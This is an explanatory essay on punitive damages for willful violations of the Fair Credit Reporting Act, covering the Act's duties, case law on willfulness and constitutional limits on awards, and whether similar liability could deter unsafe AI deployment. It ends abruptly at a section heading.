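# Punitive damages for willful violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and whether similar liability would deter unsafe AI deployment

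## What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires and what violations cost

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a United States law passed in 1970, governs companies that collect information about consumers and sell it to others for decisions about lending, hiring, insurance and rental housing. It was the first federal law on how private businesses use personal information, according to *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a guide from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Consumers can sue companies over violations of many of its rules. If a violation is willful, the court can also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish and deter.

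Retail Credit Co., the first major American credit reporting company, opened in 1899, long before the Act. But Beales (2003), then head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, told a Senate committee that credit remained mostly a personal matter between people who knew each other until after the Second World War. Lenders who don't know a borrower need another way to judge the risk, such as a credit report. The Congressional Research Service's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2013) describes the Act's purpose as ensuring that the information in these reports is accurate and that procedures exist for correcting errors.

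### Who is involved

Banks, lenders and debt collectors, usually called furnishers, supply most of the raw information, such as who borrowed how much and who paid late. Credit bureaus compile this information and sell it as reports. The three largest bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The Act's term, "consumer reporting agency", also covers firms that run background checks on job applicants and prospective tenants, and these firms have the same duties. Lenders, employers, landlords and insurers use the reports. The Act allows a bureau to sell a report only to someone with a "permissible purpose", a limit that the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, counts among the Act's main privacy protections.

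In this chain, the lender is Equifax's customer and the consumer buys nothing, so a person whose file is wrong cannot take their business to a more careful bureau. The law matters here in large part because a bureau's errors mostly harm people who have no commercial leverage over it.

Errors in consumer reports can do people serious harm. Chi Chi Wu (2026), in *Promoting Access to Credit for Everyday Americans*, testimony to a House subcommittee for the National Consumer Law Center, described three lawsuits. In one, Equifax mixed the file of David Anthony Taylor, a veteran, with that of David Allan Taylor, who had a different birth date and Social Security number. The veteran had put his house on the market and been preapproved for a new mortgage, but the other man's bad debts stopped him from closing on the new home. Six months of disputes did not fix the file, and he spent months in a motel.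 In another, a tenant-screening subsidiary of TransUnion reported that a man named Cayler had convictions for sexual offenses against a child, though he had none. The landlord first refused him, then accepted him on condition that he pay six months' rent in advance, more than $18,000. Wu took both accounts from the plaintiffs' complaints, so they are allegations and not findings.

In the third case, a jury awarded both compensation and punitive damages to Cornelius, an Uber driver in Alaska. SambaSafety, a background-check company, reported that the state had withdrawn her driving license, and Uber deactivated her account. She disputed the report twice and sent a copy of her valid license, but according to Wu, SambaSafety never contacted the state's motor vehicle department. Cornelius lost 13 months of income, which was about $7,000 a month in the tourist season.

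### Three duties

The Act runs to dozens of sections, but three duties carry most of the weight in disputes about false reports.

The basic accuracy rule for bureaus is section 1681e(b) of the U.S. Code, *Compliance procedures*, which requires them to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person concerned whenever they prepare a report. An error alone does not break this rule, but a bureau can be liable if unreasonable procedures lead to a false report.

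What counts as reasonable is open to argument, though regulators have given some guidance. *Fair Credit Reporting Act Update—2022* (Smith and Bartholomew, 2023), a survey by two practicing lawyers, describes a November 2021 opinion from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance. The agency said that a bureau does not meet the standard if it matches records to people by first and last name alone, and that adding date of birth might not be enough either. A bureau can therefore learn from guidance that a particular method is unlawful, but there is no list of safe methods.

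**Disputes.** When a consumer tells a bureau that an entry is wrong, section 1681i of the U.S. Code gives the bureau five business days to notify the furnisher that supplied the entry and pass on all the relevant information it has received. Within 30 days, the bureau must review what the consumer sent and complete a "reasonable reinvestigation" free of charge. It gets up to 15 more days if the consumer sends new information during that period. The bureau must correct or delete any entry that it finds inaccurate or incomplete or cannot verify, so the consumer does not have to prove the entry false.

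Furnishers have a matching duty under section 1681s-2(b). Once a bureau passes on a dispute, the furnisher must investigate, review the material the bureau sent, report back, and correct its own reporting if it cannot verify that the entry is accurate. Section 1681s-2(a) also bars furnishers from supplying information they know or have reasonable cause to believe is inaccurate, but only federal and state officials can enforce that rule, so consumers cannot sue over it.

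As a result, a consumer who complains only to the bank cannot sue it under the Act, however badly it handles the complaint. The consumer must first dispute the entry with the bureau and wait for the bureau to forward the dispute, and can sue if the bank then fails to investigate properly. By then the bank has notice that a specific entry may be wrong, which probably makes it harder to pass off a failure as an innocent mistake.

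Section 1681m of Title 15 of the U.S. Code requires anyone who takes "adverse action" based on a report, such as refusing a loan, to tell the consumer, so that the consumer has a chance to find and dispute errors. The notice must name the bureau that supplied the report and explain that the consumer can get a free copy and dispute what is in it.

Consumers generally cannot sue over a missing notice. In 2003, Congress added a subsection to section 1681m that exempts "this section" from the Act's provisions on private lawsuits. A federal appeals court held in *Thelma Perry v. First Nat'l Bank* (2006) that the exemption covers all of section 1681m, not just the new subsection. A Virginia federal court noted in 2011 that very few courts had disagreed, according to material from the law firm Severson & Werson. A credit bureau that mixes up two files or a bank that ignores a dispute can therefore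 face punitive damages, but a lender that rejects an applicant without explaining why generally cannot.

### Two tiers of liability

Under the Act, the FTC can seek civil penalties for a knowing pattern of violations. Consumers also have a private right of action, meaning they can sue over violations of the accuracy and dispute duties themselves. They must sue within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of the violation itself.

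What a consumer can win depends on the defendant's state of mind. In the U.S. Code, section 1681o (*Civil liability for negligent noncompliance*) covers careless violations, and section 1681n (*Civil liability for willful noncompliance*) covers willful ones, which include both knowing and reckless violations.

| | Negligent violation (1681o) | Willful violation (1681n) |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Actual damages | Actual damages, or $100 to $1,000 |
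| Punitive damages | None | Whatever "the court may allow", with no stated limit |
| Costs and lawyer's fees | Yes, if the consumer wins | Yes, if the consumer wins |

Actual damages are money for losses that the plaintiff proves. Lost wages are the clearest example, but distress can also count. Statutory damages are a sum or range set by the statute, such as the $100 to $1,000 range, and the defendant owes them even if the plaintiff cannot show how much they lost. Punitive damages are added to either kind. The last row of the table is fee-shifting, which makes a losing defendant pay the winning plaintiff's lawyer. Otherwise, American litigants usually pay their own lawyers, even when they win.

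Under the original 1970 Act, a willful violation brought actual damages, punitive damages and fees, but no fixed sum, and only bureaus and users of reports could be liable. In 1996 Congress added the $100 to $1,000 range and extended liability to "any person" who willfully breaks the Act. The same legislation created the furnishers' duties, which exposed banks and debt collectors to punitive damages about 25 years after the bureaus.

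Section 1681h(e) of the Act bars most defamation and ordinary negligence suits over false credit reports when they rest on information that the consumer obtained through the Act's own disclosures, unless the defendant acted with malice or intent to injure. Many consumers therefore have few remedies beyond the two tiers in the table.

The gap between liability for negligent and willful violations is widest in a class action, a single lawsuit that decides the claims of many people treated alike. Suppose a bureau used the same bad procedure on 200,000 people, none of whom can prove a loss. The bureau owes them nothing if the violation was negligent, but if it was willful, the bureau owes between $20 million and $200 million before any punitive damages, assuming all 200,000 have valid claims.

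The bureaus' trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association, objects to this arithmetic. Its *Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) Civil Liability Reform* (2026) describes the Act as an outlier. By the association's account, four comparable consumer finance laws cap total statutory damages in a class action, while the Act does not. Three of the four allow no punitive damages, and the fourth, on discrimination in lending, caps them at $10,000. Whether or not the complaint is fair, the comparison confirms that unlimited punitive damages are unusual even within American consumer law. The association also counts 8,369 suits under the Act in 2025, up 37 percent from the year before.

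### The deterrence argument

The claim that this threat keeps credit reporting honest comes mainly from consumer advocates. They have made it most directly in opposing the *FCRA Liability Harmonization Act* (2025), a bill that would abolish the punitive damages. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' letter to the House committee considering the bill, *Recommended votes on H.R. 5775, H.R. 8141, and H.R. 9330* (2026), describes punitive damages as a remedy "to punish and deter severe credit reporting misconduct" and calls liability "a proven incentive for companies to comply with the law". Wu makes a moral argument, testifying that flagrant conduct "can lead to punitive damages, and it should". The National Consumer Law Center, opposing an earlier bill, warned that limits on damages would let bad actors mislabel people "without fear of meaningful consequences".

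The association's letter cites no study to support the word "proven." It also describes credit reporting as one of the most complained-about industries in the country. Both claims could be true, since errors might be even more common without the threat, but the complaints are not evidence for the first.

*House Bill Would Let Companies Off the Hook for Known & Devastating Mistakes*, a HuffPost commentary on the earlier bill, explains how advocates expect punitive damages to deter violations. A company might find it cheaper to keep reporting false information and occasionally pay statutory damages, and punitive damages make that choice more expensive.

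Suppose a credit bureau could prevent 10,000 false reports a year by spending $2 million on better matching. If one in a thousand of the people affected sues and each wins $20,000, the bureau pays $200,000, so it saves money by not improving its matching. Punitive damages would have to average $180,000 a case to bring the total to $2 million, the cost of better matching. The total would also reach $2 million without punitive damages if one in a hundred of those affected sued.

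The total a company pays for violations depends on how many people sue and win, as well as on the size of each award. That number depends on whether someone without a provable loss has a claim worth bringing, and on whether a lawyer will take a case worth a few thousand dollars. The National Consumer Law Center's *Oppose FCRA Liability Reduction and Reseller Immunity Acts* (2026), backed by 38 groups, calls fee-shifting "an essential part" of how the Act works. The number of successful suits also depends on whether a court can tell that the defendant broke a rule. A company that cannot tell in advance what the rule requires has no clear way to avoid the penalty, however large it is.

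Anyone who wants to borrow this model for artificial intelligence, and threaten the companies that build AI systems with punitive damages for unsafe deployment, needs four premises:

1. The threat of punitive damages deters false credit reporting.
2. It does so only with statutory damages, fee-shifting and a clear duty beside it.
3. A liability regime for AI harms could supply these supports.
4. AI developers would respond to the threat as credit bureaus do.

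The argument depends on all four. If the threat has not made bureaus more careful, it is not a model for AI law. If it has, but only because of the supports, then a law that gave AI victims punitive damages and nothing else would leave out what made the threat work. Whether the supports can be rebuilt for AI depends partly on the harms. False credit entries are a familiar mistake that affects many people in much the same way, so a fixed sum of $100 to $1,000 suits them reasonably well. The right fixed sum is much less obvious when an AI system helps someone carry out a cyberattack.

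Developers facing similar liability might respond in ways other than taking more care. The Consumer Data Industry Association says that the cost of defending Fair Credit Reporting Act suits pushes businesses to settle even meritless ones, and that some smaller lenders may stop furnishing information to bureaus. The association has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, some companies respond by settling or by leaving the activity, and neither makes credit reports more accurate.

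## When a violation counts as willful

Statutory and punitive damages require a willful violation, meaning a knowing or reckless one, so most of the threat depends on how courts define those words. A company is reckless if it runs an unjustifiably high risk of breaking the law, and it either knew of the risk or should have known because the risk was so obvious.

Suppose a tenant-screening company matches criminal records to applicants by name alone and reports a stranger's conviction. The violation is knowing if the company's managers understand that the Act forbids the method and use it anyway. It is probably reckless if thousands of people have complained, most of them were right, and nobody at the company has asked why. It is negligent if a reasonably careful company would have tested the method and this one didn't. If the company's procedures were sound and a court clerk typed the wrong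 name, the report is false but the company has probably not violated the accuracy rule.

A plaintiff does not have to prove ill will. In *Lloyd v. FedLoan Servicing* (2024), the Eighth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, required "conscious disregard for the rights of others" but not "malice or evil motive". The plaintiff, Chiya Lloyd, still lost. FedLoan, a student loan servicer, had confirmed to credit bureaus that as of August 24, 2019, she was 90 days late on payments due on June 26, only 59 days earlier. She needed three disputes to clear her file. All three judges agreed that she had not shown a willful violation. The majority noted that FedLoan had answered each dispute and corrected something each time. One judge would have let a jury consider negligence, since "merely counting the days on the calendar would have sufficed."

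Experian similarly escaped a willfulness verdict after failing to investigate a dispute from a consumer named Shaun Younger. It had diverted his letter under its policy on suspicious mail, according to Bloomberg Law's *Experian Beats Credit Reporting Dispute in Eleventh Circuit* (2020). A jury found the violation both negligent and willful. In *Shaun J Younger v. Experian Information Solutions Inc* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the willfulness finding for lack of proof and let the rest of the verdict stand.

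### Safeco v. Burr

Appeals courts used to disagree about whether a reckless violation was willful. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007) settled the question.

Safeco, an insurer, used credit reports to set prices for new customers. It offered Charles Burr and Shannon Massey rates above its best ones and did not send them the "adverse action" notice that the Act requires when a report has counted against someone. They joined a proposed class action for statutory and punitive damages. The Court heard the case together with a similar one against another insurer, GEICO. Most courts now hold that consumers cannot sue over these notices, but the Court's definition of "willfully" applies to every duty in the Act.

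The insurers argued that only a knowing violation could be willful. Justice David Souter's opinion for the Court, reproduced by FindLaw, rejected this because courts in civil cases generally treat recklessness as a form of willfulness, and the Act's wording supports that reading. The Act sets a higher minimum award against anyone who obtains a report "knowingly without a permissible purpose". If every willful violation had to be knowing, the word "knowingly" would be redundant.

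So far this was a victory for consumers, but the Court then had to decide whether Safeco had been reckless. The notice requirement covers an "increase in any charge" for insurance. Safeco had taken this to exclude a first quote, because a new customer has no earlier price to increase. The Court disagreed and held that a first quote can be an increase, which meant that Safeco might well have broken the law. (The record did not show whether the credit reports had actually raised the two customers' rates.)

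The Court still found no recklessness, because Safeco's reading was wrong but not "objectively unreasonable". The Act does not specify what an increase should be measured from, and a trial judge had found Safeco's reading convincing enough to rule in its favor. When Safeco adopted its policy, no appeals court had addressed the question, and the Federal Trade Commission had given no authoritative guidance. A letter from a member of the Commission's staff supported the plaintiffs' view, but the staff member wrote in it that the opinion was informal and did not bind the Commission.

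The appeals court had proposed a different test, which would have protected a company that tried "diligently and in good faith" to follow the law and reached a tenable but mistaken reading. A company that deliberately avoided learning its duties would normally have been liable. A judge applying that test has to find out how the company made its decision, so the appeals court had sent GEICO's case back to the trial court. The Supreme Court held that this inquiry was unnecessary.

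The plaintiffs had argued that evidence of bad faith should count. In footnote 20 of the opinion, the Court answered that if the text, court rulings and official guidance allow more than one reasonable reading, a company that follows one of them is not a knowing or reckless violator, "whatever their subjective intent may have been."

Lower courts have applied the footnote as written. In a case against Quicken Loans, the Eleventh Circuit saw no need to examine employees' emails about compliance once the plaintiff had failed to show that the company's reading was unreasonable, according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *Eleventh Circuit Emphasizes Consumer's Burden of Establishing Lender's Unreasonability*. In *Shimon v. Equifax* (2021), the Second Circuit went further and ruled that a company need not prove it held the reading at the time, so its lawyers can find one after the consumer has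 sued.

Not every judge has accepted this. In *Milbourne v. JRK Residential America, LLC* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia held that the *Safeco* defense did not apply to a company that had not interpreted the statute when it acted. But *Shimon* is an appeals court ruling, so it carries more weight than a trial court's decision.

### Why punishment needs a clear duty

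The argument for Safeco is that companies should have fair warning before they are punished. Punishment is supposed to deter forbidden conduct, but companies can only avoid that conduct if they can tell what is forbidden. If the law supports two readings and a company picks the one that judges later reject, punishing it may make other companies more cautious, but it treats a reasonable guess like defiance. Liability can also be very large, because a company that misreads a word like "increase" repeats the mistake with every customer.

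The threat of punitive damages is therefore strongest where the text of the Act is plain, or where an appeals court or regulator has already explained it. It is much weaker for a new practice that nobody has ruled on, even a harmful one, which limits how far punitive damages can deter false reports.

In *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a consumer does not have to show that the company broke "clearly established law" to prove a willful violation. An earlier ruling against the same practice helps a plaintiff a great deal, but a company can also be liable without one if its reading of the statute was unreasonable from the start.

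### Belief matters under the False Claims Act

Sixteen years after Safeco, the Supreme Court took a different approach to the False Claims Act, which imposes triple damages on anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for payment to the government. The Act defines "knowingly" to include "reckless disregard" of the truth. Whistleblowers had accused two pharmacy operators, SuperValu and Safeway, of overcharging Medicare and Medicaid. The programs required the companies to report their "usual and customary" prices, but the companies allegedly reported prices higher than the discounted prices they widely offered the public.

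The appeals court applied Safeco and ruled for the pharmacies. It reasoned that their actual beliefs did not matter because "usual and customary" was open to interpretation, their reading was reasonable, and no authoritative guidance had ruled it out. According to The Anti-Fraud Coalition, an advocacy group, defense lawyers had often made this argument even where there was evidence that their clients knew they were doing wrong.

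In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that the phrase's ambiguity did not protect the pharmacies if they had correctly understood the phrase and believed their claims were false.

Suppose a company's lawyer writes in a memo that a planned practice is probably illegal, though there is a reasonable argument for it and no court has ruled on the question. If the company goes ahead and loses, the memo could be the main evidence against it under the False Claims Act. In a credit reporting case, a judge who agrees that the argument is reasonable has no reason to consider the memo.

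Part of the explanation is that the two laws use different words. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* (2023) notes that the False Claims Act borrows from the common law of fraud, which focuses on what the speaker believed. The Court did not overrule Safeco, but it cautioned that Safeco had not set categorical rules about knowledge and recklessness or created a general "safe harbor" for anyone who can later produce a reasonable reading. The Congressional Research Service expected the effect on other laws to be limited, but acknowledged that lower courts might read phrases like "reckless disregard" in other statutes the same way.

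Courts do not seem to have changed how they use Safeco in credit reporting cases since the SuperValu decision. A federal court in Alabama applied Safeco eleven weeks after that decision, and an appeals court in California applied it in August 2025. Neither court mentioned SuperValu. Two federal agencies that filed a brief supporting the consumer in the Alabama case didn't cite SuperValu either, and argued instead that the company's reading failed the Safeco test.

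### When the meaning of the statute is unclear

The Alabama case shows how lenient the test can be. Jessica Nelson found two wrong addresses, a misspelled maiden name and an incorrect Social Security number in her Experian file. She wrote three letters. Experian deleted some of the errors without telling her and never contacted the companies that supplied the data. It argued that its duty to reinvestigate covers only information that bears on a person's creditworthiness, and that names, addresses and Social Security numbers do not.

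In *Nelson v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc.* (2023), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama found that the Act's "plain language" required Experian to investigate disputes over identifying details. The duty covers "any item of information" in a consumer's file, and other sections of the Act treat addresses and Social Security numbers as part of the file. Nelson still lost, because no court had decided the exact question and Experian had some support for its reading. Two appeals courts had read "file" narrowly in disputes about what bureaus must disclose, and a regulation excused furnishers from investigating some disputes over identifying details. The judge thought that both rulings were wrong and that the regulation did not cover bureaus, but held that Experian's reading was not objectively unreasonable.

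The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Federal Trade Commission (2024) urged the appeals court to reverse. They argued that the two rulings, at most, limited "file" to information that appears or might appear in a credit report, and Experian's website lists names, addresses and Social Security numbers among what people will see in their reports. Experian had also sent Nelson the disputed details when she asked for her file. This seems a strong reply because it works even under the rulings Experian relied on.

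In *Nelson v. Experian Information Solutions Inc* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit did not decide whether the violation was willful, or whether there had been one. It held that Nelson lacked standing, which in federal court requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury. She had spent time and about $20 on certified mail, but she had not shown that anyone outside Experian had seen the errors. The court set aside the 2023 judgment and left the trial judge to decide whether the case should go back to state court, where it began.

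The California decision, the Ninth Circuit's *Grijalva v. ADP Screening and Selection Services* (2025), did reach the merits. Tracie Ann Grijalva had a conditional job offer when ADP, a background-check company, reported that the government had excluded her from federal health care programs. ADP also reported that the exclusion was based on Arizona's 2011 revocation of her nursing assistant license. The employer withdrew the offer.

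With some exceptions, the Act bars bureaus from reporting adverse information more than seven years old. The appeals court held that ADP could report the exclusion, because it was still in force, but broke the law by reporting the revocation behind it. However, the Act does not define an "adverse item of information", the trial judge had agreed with ADP, and an expert had testified that ADP's reading was consistent with industry practice. One of the three appeals judges also thought that reporting the revocation was lawful. The court found ADP's reading reasonable and ruled that ADP owed Grijalva nothing.

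She could not recover for negligence either. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, a reasonable reading of the statute defeats both willfulness and negligence claims. The court said that where the text is unclear and no appeals court has interpreted it, a defendant will "nearly always avoid liability". The federal agencies argued in Nelson's case that the Eleventh Circuit's rule is different, and that some support in the text or in earlier rulings is not enough to defeat a negligence claim there. A consumer who can prove a loss may therefore have a better chance in some regions than in others.

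The Ninth Circuit treats a reading that contradicts the Act's plain words as unreasonable, even if no court has considered the question before. That is hard to reconcile with the Alabama ruling, in which the judge found that the plain language required an investigation but still excused Experian. Whether a violation counts as willful depends a lot on how ambiguous the judge finds the text.

### When the required level of care is unclear

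Some duties are hard to apply even when their meaning is clear. People can agree on what "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" means and still disagree about whether a company should have audited its suppliers. An appeals court can settle what "increase" means for every insurer in its region, but it can't settle in one ruling how much checking is enough, because that depends on each company's data, error rate and alternatives. A duty of reasonable care for AI developers would leave similar questions open.

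The First Circuit's *McIntyre v. RentGrow, Inc.* (2022) dealt with a duty of this kind. RentGrow screened tenants using court records bought from a TransUnion subsidiary. Its report on Patricia McIntyre listed an eviction suit without mentioning that the landlord had withdrawn it. It also left out that she had fully paid the judgment in another case more than two years earlier.

RentGrow did not check the records against court files, and its representative testified that the company knew little about how the supplier collected them. Over two years, consumers disputed 6,194 of the 272,893 reports that contained civil court records, or about 2.3 percent. Of the 2,953 disputes about evictions, 2,526 led to changes. TransUnion had largely stopped including civil judgments in its own credit reports after a 2015 settlement with state attorneys general, but its subsidiary kept selling records of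 them to companies like RentGrow.

The court held that a jury could find these procedures unreasonable but not reckless. RentGrow had tested rival suppliers' data and found its own supplier's data the most reliable. It also filtered out roughly a quarter of the records it received and had corrected McIntyre's report promptly when she complained. Her main evidence that RentGrow had been warned was a 2015 publication in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau criticized bureaus for never auditing their suppliers of public records. The judges thought its four short paragraphs were too vague for RentGrow to conclude from them that its procedures as a whole were unlawful.

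McIntyre's negligence claim had already failed because she could not prove a loss, so she recovered nothing. The court declined to consider whether the rate of disputes should itself have warned RentGrow, because her lawyers did not develop that argument on appeal. A plaintiff who did might do better, particularly since about 86 percent of the eviction disputes had led to changes.

The judges also disagreed about the test. The majority would follow Safeco and ask whether the company's reading was reasonable when the company relies on its interpretation of an unclear text. When the dispute is about how careful the company was, the majority would look at all the circumstances and ask whether the company ignored facts that made a violation an obvious risk. Judge Sandra Lynch would have asked in both situations whether the company's position was objectively unreasonable.

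The majority's approach gives consumers more ways to prove willfulness. Complaint figures, failed audits and ignored warnings can all help show that the risk was obvious, even if no court has ruled on the procedure in question. A company can therefore be punished for violating an open standard, but only if it had warning from its own experience or from specific guidance.

### Sparing the first offender

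Footnote 20 of Safeco protects even companies that acted in bad faith, provided that their reading of the Act was reasonable. Insurers welcomed the ruling. Claims Journal (2007) quoted a lawyer for the American Insurance Association who described the protection more narrowly, as covering insurers who make "good faith efforts" to obey the Act. Thirteen state insurance commissioners had favored the appeals court's lower threshold, arguing that it would motivate companies to comply.

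The commissioners had a point, because under Safeco a company gains little by asking what an unclear rule requires. It can wait until someone sues and then look for a defensible answer. Fair warning is a good reason to protect a company that studied the law and got it wrong, but a much weaker reason to protect one that never thought about the law or believed it was breaking it. Courts could keep most of the fairness by limiting the defense to readings the company held at the time, as the judge did in Milbourne. They would then have to examine what the company's lawyers had advised, which could lengthen trials and might discourage some companies from asking for candid advice.

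The defense that a company read the law reasonably also hurts the first person to challenge a practice, who can be right about the law and still lose. In principle, that person's case warns other companies. After Grijalva's case, a bureau in the western states can hardly claim that the law on old license revocations is unsettled. But a case gives that warning only if the court decides whether the company broke the law. A judge can skip that question and rule only that the company's reading was reasonable, as the trial court did in *Marie Ann Fuges v. Southwest Financial Services*. The next company is then free to use the same defense. The Ninth Circuit has urged judges to decide the violation first, so that the law does not stagnate.

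Nelson's case produced no such warning, because after four years of litigation the Eleventh Circuit has not decided whether a bureau must investigate a dispute about a wrong name or address. Another bureau could still argue that it need not. TransUnion had a weaker defense when consumers sued over alerts that wrongly linked them to a government sanctions list, because an appeals court had ruled against the company in an earlier case about the same kind of alert.

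## How large punitive damages can be

The Act sets no limit on punitive damages, so juries propose an amount and judges review it. Economists have a fairly precise account of how large the amount should be, but judges apply a constitutional test based on different concerns. When few victims ever recover anything, that test usually limits awards to well below the amount economists would recommend.

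### Paying for the victims who never recover

A company that breaks the Act usually compensates only some of the people it harms. Others never discover the error, don't sue, or can't prove their case. Let H be the harm to one person and p the chance that the company has to pay for it. If each successful plaintiff receives only H, the company pays an average of pH per victim, which is less than the harm. For the average to equal H, each successful plaintiff must receive H/p. Compensation accounts for H of that, and punitive damages make up the rest:

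punitive damages = H/p − H = H(1 − p)/p

Suppose a false report costs each victim $2,000 and one victim in ten recovers. That victim should receive $20,000, so that the company pays for the losses of all ten. Of that award, $18,000 is punitive, a 9 to 1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. If only one victim in a hundred recovers, the award rises to $200,000, of which $198,000 is punitive, a ratio of 99 to 1.

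The idea that damages should be higher when wrongdoers might escape liability goes back to the eighteenth century. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) gave a well-known modern version in *Punitive Damages*. They argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If a company was certain to be held liable, their formula gives zero punitive damages, however badly the company behaved. A company can also escape by going bankrupt before it pays, which is a particular worry with very large AI harms.

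The formula does not account for the defendant's state of mind, but the Act allows punitive damages only for willful violations. A negligent bureau that compensates one victim in ten therefore pays for only about a tenth of the harm, excluding legal fees.

The formula H/p, the harm divided by the chance of punishment, is difficult to apply to a real case because nobody can count the errors that victims never discover. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, also compared three ways of setting penalties and found that under two of them, H/p generally does not give the best deterrence. Under one of the two, the best penalty is equal to H/p or lower, and under the other it can be higher or lower. H/p is a useful benchmark, but a court that departs from it is not necessarily making a mistake.

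### The constitutional limit

The U.S. Supreme Court has held that a "grossly excessive" punitive award violates the constitutional right to due process. Since *BMW v. Gore* (1996), judges have looked at how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and how the award compares with civil penalties for similar conduct. In credit reporting cases, they mostly ignore the civil penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can seek up to $2,500 for each knowing violation, but several courts have found that this penalty is not truly comparable to a private award.

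*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) added rough numerical limits, which the Ninth Circuit summarized in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020). A ratio of punitive damages to compensation above single digits rarely satisfies due process, and a ratio above four to one may be close to the constitutional limit. When the compensation is already substantial, the limit may be lower still. There is no fixed maximum, however, and courts can allow a higher ratio if an especially bad act caused only a small economic loss. In *Saunders v. Branch Banking and Trust* (2008), a credit reporting case against a bank, a federal appeals court allowed an unusually high ratio of 80 to 1.

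If a court allows punitive damages of at most nine times compensatory damages, a successful plaintiff receives at most 10H, and the company pays an average of at most 10pH per victim. That covers the full harm only if at least one victim in ten recovers. In the example where one in a hundred recovers, the plaintiff gets $20,000 instead of $200,000, and the company pays an average of $200 for each $2,000 of harm. If the limit is 4 to 1, the company pays an average of $100, and full deterrence requires at least one victim in five to recover.

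The two approaches also differ on whose harm counts. Under the formula, one plaintiff's award covers the harm to everyone who never recovered damages. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case. The jury can consider those injuries when it decides how reprehensible the conduct was, so they can still raise the award, but only within the range that judges accept.

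Reprehensibility is the most important part of the constitutional test. Courts ask whether the harm was physical or economic, whether the defendant disregarded anyone's health or safety, whether the victim was financially vulnerable, whether the conduct was repeated, and whether it involved malice or deceit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California thought these questions were only marginally relevant to credit reporting, where the harm is rarely physical. An AI developer whose recklessness led to injuries would probably fare worse on the first two.

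### Sandra Cortez and the sanctions list

Several of these limits came up in litigation over a single TransUnion product. The U.S. Treasury Department keeps a list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans generally may not do business. In 2002 TransUnion began selling lenders OFAC Advisor, an add-on to its credit reports named after the Treasury office that keeps the list. The add-on put an alert on a report if the applicant's name resembled one on the list.

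A contractor, Accuity, did the matching by first and last name only. TransUnion often had the applicant's date of birth but did not compare it with the list. For other data, such as tax liens and bankruptcies, it required at least one identifier besides the name. It treated the alerts differently because it had decided that the Act did not apply to them, reasoning that Accuity stored the list and TransUnion did not.

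In March 2005 Sandra Cortez, who was 60, went to buy a car in Colorado. She had already checked her TransUnion report, which showed a very good credit score and no alerts. According to the Third Circuit's *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010), the version TransUnion sent the dealer contained alerts matching her to Sandra Cortes Quintero, a woman 27 years younger. The finance manager told Cortez he would have to check with the FBI. She waited for hours while the dealership held her car keys and down payment, and got the car that evening after the staff decided she "probably" was not the person named in the alerts.

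Cortez contacted TransUnion four times. Its staff first told her that her report contained no alert, then wrote that they could not determine what she was asking for. They finally wrote that the disputed information did not appear on her report, but the dealer still found it there in June 2005, and a landlord found it a year later. TransUnion had a policy of never investigating disputes about these alerts. It blocked the alert on Cortez's report only after she sued.

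In 2007 a jury awarded her $50,000 in actual damages and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge thought the punitive award was excessive and let her choose between reducing it to $100,000 and having a new trial on damages. She accepted the reduction under protest, and the Third Circuit held that she could not then appeal it.

The appeals judges wrote that they were "troubled" by the reduction. They thought the jury had good reason to be angry, and that an award that could put a corner shop out of business would not deter a company worth close to a billion dollars. They also held that $100,000 did "not even begin to approach the outer limit" of what the Constitution allows. The original award, at 15 to 1, might well have exceeded that limit, but the Constitution did not require a reduction to 2 to 1. A trial judge can therefore use the ordinary power to reduce a verdict to keep punitive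 damages lower than the Constitution requires.

TransUnion argued that it could not have been reckless because no appeals court had yet decided whether the Act covered these alerts. The Third Circuit applied *Safeco* and rejected the argument. The Act defines a consumer's file as all the information a bureau keeps on that person "regardless of how the information is stored", and the judges thought this definition far too clear for the lack of earlier rulings to excuse TransUnion.

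The jury awarded punitive damages for conduct it found willful, which was withholding the alerts from Cortez, refusing to investigate, and failing to note her dispute on later reports. It found TransUnion only negligent in matching by name alone. But the Third Circuit called it "reprehensible" that TransUnion had not at least compared birth dates where it could, so after August 2010 TransUnion knew that an appeals court had criticized the practice.

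### What TransUnion changed

TransUnion continued matching by name alone until 2013. The Ninth Circuit described the company's changes as "surprisingly few". In November 2010 TransUnion changed the wording of the alert from a "match" to a "potential match". It also began requiring first and last names to match exactly, which cut the false match rate from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

False matches fell tenfold within months of the Third Circuit's decision. But Treasury officials had also written to TransUnion in October 2010, warning that a product without "rudimentary checks" could harm innocent consumers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the lawsuit. The punitive damages were about $100,000, a tiny amount for a company of TransUnion's size.

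The remaining alerts were still of little value. TransUnion could not show that any alert it had ever sold was correct. Two other firms, Experian and DealerTrack, screened Sergio Ramirez against the same list in February 2011 and correctly reported that he was not on it, so more accurate screening was possible at the time.

TransUnion also changed its disclosures. From January 2011, flagged consumers who asked for their files received a credit report that did not mention the alert. Within a day, TransUnion sent them a separate letter saying "as a courtesy" that their name was a potential match, but the letter did not explain how to dispute it. In July 2011, TransUnion began including the alerts in the reports it sent to consumers.

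### Ramirez v. TransUnion

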